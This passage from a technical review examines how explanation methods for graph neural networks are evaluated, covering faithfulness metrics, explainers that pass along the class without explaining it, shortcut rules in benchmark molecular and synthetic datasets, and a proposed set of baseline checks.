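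A score of zero can also be uninformative. Zhang and colleagues turn an explainer's output into guidance by finding the connected pattern the explainer highlights most often and marking every copy of it. On a synthetic dataset whose motif is a triangle, this pattern was often three nodes in a row. Such paths occur nearly everywhere, so every node counted as important and the guided model trained exactly like the ordinary one, which gave many explainers a score of zero.

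EGS scores an explainer without using annotations, but the score still depends on whether the explanation matches the cause of the label. Suppose the original GNN counts oxygens, and this shortcut fails for heavier molecules, which tend to have more oxygens. Guiding a new model towards the oxygens would hurt it, while guiding it towards the nitro group would help, so the faithful explanation would get the lower score. This is acceptable if the aim is to discover chemistry, but it makes EGS a poor test of faithfulness.

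The molecular tests also favoured the annotated motifs, because Zhang and colleagues filtered the data so that only the positive class contained those motifs. Tan and colleagues did much the same to make Mutag0.

### Stability, compactness and pertinence

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, take the opposite view, that an explanation should reflect the model even where the model departs from human-defined labels. Besides running time, they propose three measures:

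- Stability is how similar the explanations are when the same explainer runs repeatedly on the same input.
- Effective compactness is the number of changes needed to alter the prediction, starting with the items that the explanation ranks highest. It stops at 100, and lower is better.
- Pertinence is the share of those steps at which the model's output is lower than it would be after the same number of changes in random order.

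They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. All the tasks concern single nodes or edges, so the results may not carry over to graph classification. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output, did well with little computation. Its edge pertinence on node classification averaged 0.86, compared with 0.54 for GNNExplainer.

Six of the eight explainers had a stability of 1.00 because they involve no randomness. An explainer that always marked the same arbitrary edges would also score 1.00. A user can use stability to decide how many times to run an explainer, which Nerini and colleagues see as its main use.

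The other two measures rely on deleting edges or replacing features, and duplicated evidence distorts them. Suppose we delete atoms from the ten-atom molecule, where the model counts only the three oxygens. The faithful ranking puts the oxygens first. Deleting one leaves the prediction positive and deleting a second turns it negative, so the effective compactness is 2.

Pertinence compares those two steps with random deletions. After one deletion the prediction is positive in any order, and Nerini and colleagues count ties as failures. After two, the faithful ranking has changed the prediction, while a random order has done so only if both deleted atoms were oxygens, which happens in 3 of 45 cases. The pertinence is therefore

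$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0 + \frac{42}{45}\right) \approx 0.47$$

Their guidelines say to reject explanations that score below 0.5, so a user who followed them would discard a perfectly faithful ranking. They acknowledge that ties can push pertinence below 0.5 and leave a correction to future work. A model whose output fell a little with each oxygen atom removed would produce fewer ties.

### Agreement between runs

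Disagreement between runs of an explainer is easy to measure and seems like a bad sign. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) ran two explainers five times each on Tree-Grid and compared the six highest-scoring edges from each run. The average distance between runs was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, where 0 means identical choices. Adding a training objective that aligns the GNN's internal vectors for the explanation with those for the original graph reduced these distances to 2.21 and 0.13.

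GNNExplainer's disagreements do not seem to come from stopping optimisation too early. In a pilot for *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, its rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 rounds.

However, some disagreement is legitimate. If a molecule has two nitro groups and the model needs only one, one run may mark the first group and the next run the other. Both explanations are sufficient, so forcing the runs to agree would make the output more consistent but not more faithful.

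Disagreement can also come from the model. In a self-interpretable GNN, an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the class from that subgraph. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that such models give inconsistent explanations when only the random seed used in training differs.

Tai and colleagues trace this to redundancy, by which they mean surplus material in the explanation, whereas structural redundancy is an overlap in the data. If training only weakly pushes the extractor to be concise, the extractor can add edges that the prediction doesn't need, and which ones it adds is a matter of chance. They report that this surplus is hard to eliminate, but that combining the explanations of several models in a simple ensemble reduces the harm.

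A small calculation shows why averaging explanations across models should help. Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, the prediction depends on four of them, and each model marks those four plus six of the other 16 at random. Two models then share only 6.25 of their ten marked bonds on average. Within one explanation, the four relevant bonds score the same as the six extra ones, so the AUROC for finding the relevant bonds is 0.81. When the scores are averaged over ten models, each relevant bond scores 1 and the others score about 0.38, which raises the AUROC almost to 1.

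*Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related inconsistency within a single model's explanations occurs mostly on unimportant features. This fits their earlier account of surplus material.

The calculation assumes that every model needs the same four bonds. With structural redundancy, models trained from different seeds may rely on different cues. If half of the models count oxygens, half recognise nitro groups, and each model's explanation of the ten-atom molecule is faithful, the average scores are 1 for the two nitro oxygens, 0.5 for the nitrogen and the hydroxyl oxygen, and 0 for the carbons. This averaged explanation has an AUROC of 0.98 against the nitro group, compared with 0.76 for the oxygen-counting models alone, even though it describes neither rule.

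### Explanations that only signal the answer

Pushing explanations to be more concise is not a safe way to remove surplus material. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a self-interpretable GNN can be accurate while its explanations have nothing to do with its reasoning. The extractor receives the whole graph, so it can infer the class and pass it to the classifier in encoded form.

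Their simplest dataset has graphs of red and blue nodes, and the class depends on which colour is more common. Every graph also has one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the class. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then always predict the correct class from the selected node's colour, although the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

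This can happen unintentionally. Azzolin and colleagues trained three types of self-interpretable GNN in the usual way, with settings that favoured small explanations. On the coloured graphs, two types produced explanations made of green and violet nodes while classifying at least 98% of graphs correctly. On graphs made from images of digits, one type was 87% accurate but highlighted background pixels. On MUTAG, two types picked out single atoms with little bearing on the class, instead of functional groups.

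To test whether faithfulness scores detect such cases, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to give irrelevant explanations. They counted how many of these explanations each score rejected, using up to 50 altered graphs for each. The table gives the range across the three model types, in percent.

| Test | Coloured graphs | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation | 12–32 | 21–70 |
| Remove the explanation | 15–27 | 4–5 |
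| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 70–75 |
| Swap everything else for part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) | 48–49 | 94–97 |

EST, their own proposal, keeps the explanation, adds back various parts of the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if the prediction ever changes. On the coloured graphs, keeping the green node and a few blue ones can change the prediction from "red" to "blue", which shows that the explanation is missing information. EST was the only test that did well or came close to the best in nearly every setting, but it still missed about half of the bad explanations of the coloured graphs. Trying more combinations raises its rejection rate, to about 65% in one experiment.

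Among the ordinarily trained models, it rejected only 2% of the explanations that one type gave for the digit graphs, and those explanations mostly marked the digit itself. But it can be too strict, because some of the partial graphs it uses are unlike the training data and may change the prediction for that reason alone.

EST also doesn't detect surplus material in an explanation, as Azzolin and colleagues point out. On a dataset of sentences, one of their models returned the entire graph as its explanation. EST rejected none of these explanations, because there was nothing left to add back that could change the prediction.

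The oxygen-counting model passes EST in the same way. Any set of atoms that includes the whole nitro group has at least two oxygens, so the prediction stays positive whatever other atoms EST adds. EST therefore accepts both the nitro group and the three oxygens.

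## Building datasets whose correct explanation is known

Tests based on deletion, retraining or agreement between runs can all give a high score to an explanation that doesn't describe the model. So researchers have also tried to build datasets in which a model must use the annotated evidence to be accurate. The best designs nearly achieve this, but most leave at least one other rule that separates the classes, and few of their makers tested for one.

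### Five ways for a ground truth to fail

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that a correct explanation can differ from the annotated one. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* lists the five problems they identified:

- **Bias term:** the model predicts one class by default, so it never looks for that class's motif.
- **Redundant evidence:** part of the motif is enough for the prediction.
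- **Trivial explanation:** a simple rule that ignores the model, such as marking the nearest nodes, matches the annotation.
- **Weak model:** the GNN has not learned the task well.
- **Misaligned architecture:** the GNN's design makes it process nodes outside the motif.

Müller and colleagues give an example of redundant evidence from Tree-Cycles, where the motif is a six-node cycle. Their decision-tree network recognises a cycle node by its neighbours, which have degree 2. The evidence for this lies two steps away, in the neighbours' own neighbours. The network does not use the node on the opposite side of the cycle, three steps away, although the annotation includes it.

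Trivial explanations are also a problem in practice. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes GraphFramEx, a 2022 comparison in which simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets. One baseline was PageRank, which ranks nodes by how well connected they are, without using the GNN.

Faber and colleagues also rejected deletion scores, partly because deleting one copy of duplicated evidence may barely change the prediction, which makes that evidence look unimportant. They recommended synthetic data with a known ground truth, provided that it avoids the five problems.

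### Infection, community and saturation

The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* names three tasks: infection, community and saturation. All three are node classification tasks, but the ideas behind them also apply to classifying whole graphs.

In the infection task, some nodes are infected, and the GNN must predict how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected one. The ground-truth explanation is the path between the two nodes. A node's own features show only whether that node is infected, so a model has to follow edges to tell two steps from three. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reuses the task and scores only nodes with a single correct path, so no other path can replace the annotated one.

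Nodes with many neighbours are more likely to be near an infected node, so a model can partly predict the distance from degree alone. Because degree is not a perfect predictor, high accuracy is better evidence that the model learned the intended rule here than on BA-2Motifs, where average degree is enough. But the annotation is arguably incomplete. To predict "three steps", a model also needs to know that no node one or two steps away is infected. An explainer that marks those healthy nodes would lose points, even though the prediction depends on them.

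In the community task, a node's label is the densely connected group it belongs to. The evidence is spread over many neighbours, so an explainer has to find all of it rather than a single decisive path.

The saturation task tests how explanation methods handle negative evidence, meaning evidence against the predicted class. Suppose the class depends on whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, and grey neighbours are irrelevant. An accurate model must weigh both red and blue. If a node has six red, two blue and three grey neighbours, the blue ones count against the prediction. GNNExplainer tends to drop both the blue and the grey neighbours, because neither helps to preserve the prediction. For tasks with two classes, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* suggests running GNNExplainer again for the other class, so that it keeps the blue neighbours. The task is named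 after a problem with gradients. When the model is almost certain, a small change to any neighbour barely changes the output, so even important neighbours have gradients near zero.

No explainer that Faber and colleagues tested mastered all three tasks. Gradient methods gave mixed results, and GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, both designed for graphs, did poorly. Individual explanations can also be poor when the average score is good. In a later study, Longa and colleagues found relatively high average plausibility on their version of the infection task, but they could hardly see the correct path in the explanations they drew.

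### ShapeGGen

ShapeGGen, the generator from *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, is meant to avoid redundant explanations, trivial explanations and weak models. Users can vary the size of the planted motif, the number of edges per node and how strongly the node features correlate with the class. When several explanations are valid, the paper scores accuracy by comparing the explainer's output with each one and keeping the best match. This deals with duplicated evidence, as long as the list of valid explanations is complete.

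The adjustable features can also create redundancy. ShapeGGen calls a feature informative if it correlates with the node's label, and a model can use such a feature instead of the motif to predict that label. The generator annotates both informative features and motifs, but the annotation can't show which of the two a trained model relies on. The paper warns that a GNN may learn only one of several rationales, or an entirely different one. A baseline without edges would show how far the features can replace the motifs in each generated dataset.

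The paper tested eight explainers, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, Integrated Gradients and SubgraphX, which searches for important connected subgraphs. SubgraphX did best on average, with explanations about two and a half times as accurate as those of the other methods. The average unfaithfulness score was 0.75 when the motif was a house and 60% lower when it was a triangle. The score is 0 when the explanation alone gives the same prediction as the full input, and rises towards 1 as the explanation becomes less faithful.

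Some of that gap may come from the cut-off, because the experiments kept only the top 25% of nodes, edges or features. If a node's neighbourhood has 12 nodes, that leaves three, which is enough for a whole triangle but only three of the five nodes in a house. Even a perfect explainer would therefore miss part of the house.

The ranking did not hold for molecules. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that gradient methods performed best on the paper's three real-world datasets.

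### Balanced combinations of chemical groups

Real molecules are more varied than generated graphs, and researchers can still know the rule if they choose the label themselves. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues used labels such as "contains both fluorine and a carbonyl group" (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen). These labels don't depend on toxicity or any other measured property, so researchers know exactly what defines the class.

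In these datasets, every combination of groups is equally common. For fluorine and carbonyl, there are 1,200 molecules with both, 1,200 with only fluorine, 1,200 with only carbonyl and 1,200 with neither. The correct answer is "yes" only for molecules with both. A model that detects only carbonyl is wrong about the molecules that have carbonyl but no fluorine, so its accuracy is 75%, the same as always answering "no". Because of this balance, a model cannot use the presence of one group to predict the presence of the other.

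It doesn't prevent atom counts from replacing a group. Finding fluorine requires only a count, and every carbonyl group contains an oxygen. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever a molecule has at least one fluorine and one oxygen, and let $q$ be the share of the fluorine-only molecules that have an oxygen somewhere. The model is wrong only about those, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{q}{4}$$

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues scored explanations of their best models, all of which exceeded 95% predictive performance. If that figure is accuracy, the counting rule would also exceed 95% only if $q$ were below 20%. Such a low $q$ is unlikely because oxygen is common in drug-like molecules, but a count-only baseline would settle the question. Their controls were random explanations and untrained models, which test the explainers and not the dataset.

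CAM and Integrated Gradients did best across tasks and architectures. When a molecule contained several copies of a group, an explainer could mark any of them without losing points. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that plausibility fell late in training, whether or not the model's accuracy on new molecules changed. Either the explainers got worse at describing the model, or the model switched to a different rule that was equally accurate.

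### B-XAIC: counting atoms and finding rings

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) applies the same idea on a larger scale. It defines seven yes-or-no tasks on 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. The tasks include detecting indoles, which are benzene rings fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen, and PAINS patterns, which are structures that often cause false positives in drug screening.

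| Task | Positive molecules | F1 of GIN | What is enough to determine the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains boron | 2.2% | 99.96 | Atom counts |
| Contains phosphorus | 12.8% | 99.98 | Atom counts |
| Contains a halogen | 56.5% | 99.94 | Atom counts |
| Contains an indole | 36.9% | 98.32 | Arrangement of atoms |
| Contains a PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 92.90 | Arrangement of atoms |
| Has more than four rings | 30.1% | 99.62 | Numbers of atoms and bonds |
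| Has a ring of more than six atoms | 5.5% | 92.98 | Arrangement of atoms |

The last column follows from the definitions and is not from the paper. In the boron, phosphorus and halogen tasks, counting atoms is the correct rule, not a shortcut. The annotation marks the same atoms that a counting model uses, so an explainer that misses them has probably failed. These tasks involve no structure, so they cannot test whether an explainer can find one.

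Finding an indole does require edges. Real molecules help because many contain similar ring systems, which a model that recognised only part of the pattern would confuse with indoles. GIN reached an F1 score of 98, compared with 88 for GCN and 67 for GAT.

The task of counting rings needs edges too, but a model doesn't have to find any rings. In a connected graph, the usual count of rings is

$$\text{rings} = \text{edges} - \text{nodes} + 1 = 1 + \sum_v \left(\frac{d_v}{2} - 1\right)$$

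where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$. Naphthalene has 11 bonds and 10 atoms, not counting hydrogens, so it has two rings. A GNN that sums over neighbours can compute every atom's degree in one layer and add up the results. This is the average-degree shortcut again, in a dataset of real molecules.

A model that used this formula would make a faithful explainer look poor. Take five benzene rings in a chain, joined by four oxygen atoms. The molecule has 34 atoms and 38 bonds, and the formula correctly gives five rings. The eight carbons attached to oxygens have degree 3 and contribute ½ each. The other 22 carbons and the four oxygens have degree 2 and contribute nothing. If the annotation marks the 30 ring carbons, the explainer's AUROC is

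$$\frac{8 \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 22 \times 4}{30 \times 4} = \frac{76}{120} \approx 0.63$$

The score would be higher in molecules with many side groups, because atoms at the end of a chain contribute −½ and would rank last.

Proszewska and colleagues found that explainers struggled most with the two tasks about the number and size of rings. They attribute this to message passing, which spreads information from an atom to its neighbours. The formula may also be a cause in the counting task. They did not train a count-only or size-only baseline, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the models use the intended rules.

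GIN may hardly have learned the large-ring task, which is the weak-model problem that Faber and colleagues described. Its F1 score is 92.98, and a model that always predicts "no" would score about 92 if the F1 scores are averages over the two classes, weighted by class size. Three versions of ProtGNN, a self-interpretable model, all score 91.63. The paper's discussion gives GIN an F1 score above 98% on every task, but its results contradict this for large rings and PAINS patterns.

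### A constant mask beats every explainer

A molecule without boron has no atom that explains the answer "no". Proszewska and colleagues say the correct explanation in this case is a mask in which no atom stands out. They give an explainer 1 point if its scores contain no outliers and 0 otherwise. For molecules with a marked part, they use AUROC. The table shows node-level results for GIN, averaged over the tasks.

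| Explainer | Marked part (AUROC) | Nothing to mark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| GraphMask | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

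Checking for false alarms is a useful addition, but the average is a poor way to rank explainers. A mask that gives every atom the same score has no outliers, so it gets 1.00 where there is nothing to mark. Where there is a marked part, every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.50. Its average of 0.75 is higher than any explainer's in the table. The two columns are more informative separately. Guided backpropagation and saliency find the marked atoms best, but they often highlight something where there is nothing to mark.

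### OpenGraphXAI: searching for a pattern

Fontanesi and colleagues start from molecules that already have labels, such as active or inactive against a type of cancer cell. They search for a pattern that is much more common in one class, then discard the molecules that don't fit. Their collection, OpenGraphXAI, contains 15 datasets with annotated patterns, and their code can generate more than 2,000 others.

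To find patterns quickly, they use Weisfeiler–Leman (WL) colouring. Each atom starts with a colour for its type. In each round, it gets a new colour that stands for the collection of its neighbours' current colours. Here is one round on nitromethane and methyl nitrite, without hydrogens:

| Molecule | Atom | Starting colour | Colour after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitromethane | Carbon | C | {N} |
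| Nitromethane | Nitrogen | N | {C, O, O} |
| Nitromethane | Each oxygen | O | {N} |
| Methyl nitrite | Carbon | C | {O} |
| Methyl nitrite | Middle oxygen | O | {C, N} |
| Methyl nitrite | Nitrogen | N | {O, O} |
| Methyl nitrite | End oxygen | O | {N} |

The colour {C, O, O} occurs only in nitromethane, so it separates the two molecules even though they have the same atom counts. A second round would use the colours in the last column, and each atom's colour would then reflect atoms two steps away. Message passing works in much the same way, and an ordinary GNN cannot distinguish graphs that WL colouring cannot. A GNN with enough layers can therefore learn a pattern defined by a colour.

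Fontanesi and colleagues build a dataset as follows:

1. Colour every molecule for several rounds.
2. For each colour, count how many molecules of each class contain it, and pick the colours with the largest difference between classes.
3. For a one-pattern dataset, keep the molecules of one class that contain the colour and the molecules of the other class that lack it. For a two-pattern dataset, pick a colour for each class and keep the molecules that contain their own class's colour and lack the other.
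4. Annotate each atom that has the colour, together with all atoms within as many steps as there were rounds.

In the example, step 4 marks all four atoms of nitromethane, which is more than the rule requires. In this version of the colouring, an atom's new colour doesn't include its own type, so the central carbon of acetic acid, whose neighbours are also one carbon and two oxygens, would get {C, O, O} too. The annotation therefore marks the nitrogen even though, after one round, either nitrogen or carbon in that position would satisfy the rule.

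### A model that cannot see its annotated pattern

The five two-pattern datasets are redundant by design. Every molecule has exactly one of the two patterns, so a model can detect just one of them and predict the other class when it is absent. Each pattern alone determines the class, so the information they share is all the information about the class, close to 1 bit.

In one of these datasets, called charlie, the pattern for class 0 is a type of atom, and the pattern for class 1 extends three steps from its centre. According to the published settings, Fontanesi and colleagues' GNN for this dataset had only one message-passing layer, so each atom's vector reflected only the atom and its immediate neighbours. The GNN therefore could not recognise the three-step pattern, yet its F1 score was perfect on the training, validation and test molecules. Checking for the atom type would be enough to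 achieve this score.

| Explainer | Plausibility, class 0 | Plausibility, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.406 |
| Saliency | 0.924 | 0.330 |
| CAM | 0.883 | 0.599 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.643 | 0.385 |
| Random | 0.501 | 0.489 |

Every explainer scores much lower on class 1. These scores are a poor measure of explainer quality, because the explainers were supposed to find a pattern that the model could not detect. This bias-term problem may also affect the other two-pattern datasets. In alfa, for example, CAM scores 0.942 for one class and 0.642 for the other.

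One-pattern datasets can have other shortcuts. Large molecules contain more patterns than small ones, so molecules chosen for having a particular pattern will tend to be larger than those chosen for lacking it. Fontanesi and colleagues took size into account when they split each dataset into training and test molecules, which makes the two sets alike but doesn't remove the difference in molecule size between the classes. They didn't test a count-only or size-only baseline, and they used only the GIN architecture.

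CAM had the highest plausibility on 13 of the 15 datasets. It has an advantage here because it computes each atom's exact contribution to this GIN's class score, so its high scores on most one-pattern datasets are fairly good evidence that the models relied on the annotated regions. Fontanesi and colleagues calculate that showing a significant difference between the explainers' rankings (p < 0.01) takes at least seven datasets, more than many earlier studies used.

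Saliency scored below 0.5 for 16 of the 20 annotated classes, so it usually ranked the pattern's atoms below the other atoms, but in B-XAIC it had the best average of any explainer. Both studies tested explainers on GINs trained on molecules, so a ranking from one benchmark may not hold on another even when the architecture and the type of data are the same.

### Nine classes from two independent factors

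The nine-class dataset in *B-cos GNNs* rules out more shortcuts. Each of its 9,000 graphs consists of a random drug-like molecule attached to a benzene ring that carries two identical halogen atoms. The class is defined by the halogen (fluorine, chlorine or bromine) and by whether the two atoms sit next to each other on the ring (ortho), with one carbon between them (meta) or opposite each other (para).

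Suppose the nine classes are equally common, so that halogen $H$ and position $P$ are independent, and the rest of the molecule is unrelated to both. A feature-only model receives some input $x$, such as the atom counts, that contains no information about the position. Whatever $x$ is, all three positions remain equally likely. The chance that the model's best guess is right is

$$\max_{h,p} \Pr(h, p \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{3} \max_h \Pr(h \mid x) \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

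The same argument applies to a structure-only model, which can identify the position but has to guess the halogen. Neither model can be more than one-third accurate, and random guessing gives one-ninth. Each factor supplies $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ of the class's $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so the information from the two factors does not overlap.

Size and average degree don't help distinguish the classes either, because moving a halogen around the ring changes neither the number of atoms nor the number of bonds. The paper relies on this construction and reports no feature-only or structure-only baseline, though one would still be worth running to reveal any accidental link between the classes and the attached molecules.

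The motif itself can still contain redundancy. The annotation marks eight atoms (the six ring carbons and the two halogens), but the shortest path between the halogens is enough to identify the class. That path contains four atoms for ortho, five for meta and six for para. An explainer that faithfully marked only this path would have an AUROC of 0.75, 0.81 or 0.88, respectively.

In practice, the models seem to use most of the ring. The paper's own model had an average AUROC of 0.99. Integrated Gradients reached 0.98 on an ordinary GNN, while GNNExplainer reached 0.69. Because the main shortcuts are ruled out, GNNExplainer's low score is more likely to reflect an error by the explainer than a low score on BA-2Motifs would be.

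### A checking procedure

Researchers can combine these lessons into a series of checks to run before they score any explainer on a new dataset.

1. **Train a count-only baseline.** Give a classifier the number of nodes of each type and no edges. If it matches the GNN, the motif is replaceable, unless counting is the intended rule, as in the boron task.

2. **Train a size-only baseline.** Give a classifier the number of nodes, the number of edges and the average degree. Include the difference between edges and nodes, which reveals the number of rings. Try a linear model as well as decision trees, which missed part of the average-degree rule in BA-2Motifs.

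3. **Shuffle the edges and retrain.** Pick two edges, a–b and c–d, replace them with a–d and c–b, and repeat many times, skipping swaps that would create a duplicate edge or join a node to itself. Every node keeps its degree, but most motifs disappear. If a GNN trained on the shuffled graphs is as accurate as before, it doesn't need the motif. BA-2Motifs would fail this check, because the house graphs would still have one more edge than the cycle graphs.

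4. **Build counterfactual pairs.** Make pairs of graphs that differ in the motif but have the same counts, such as a molecule with a nitro group and the same molecule with those three atoms attached through an oxygen. A model that only counts gives both the same answer, so it never gets both right. Then do the reverse by keeping the motif and changing the counts, for example by adding an oxygen elsewhere. The prediction should stay the same.

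5. **Repeat with several architectures and random seeds.** Score explainers only on models that pass the pair test, and report the results for each model separately. The number of layers should also be large enough for the model to see the whole motif.

The baselines and the shuffling show whether the dataset allows another rule. Of these checks, only the pairs show whether a particular trained model uses the motif. Their weakness is that the edited graphs may be unlike the training data. Adding some pairs to the training set reduces this problem and discourages the model from learning the shortcut. The nine-class dataset does something similar, since its ortho, meta and para versions differ only in where the halogens are.

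Sometimes no such pair can exist. Any molecule with more than four rings has at least four more bonds than atoms, so removing the extra rings always changes the number of atoms or bonds. The annotation then describes one of several correct rules, and plausibility cannot measure faithfulness, however accurate the model is.

*Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* introduced MixMotif, a dataset with an adjustable bias that gives the GNN something other than the motif to rely on. A faithful explainer should give different explanations for models trained with and without the bias, but PGExplainer gave similar ones and continued to highlight the motif when the model was biased.
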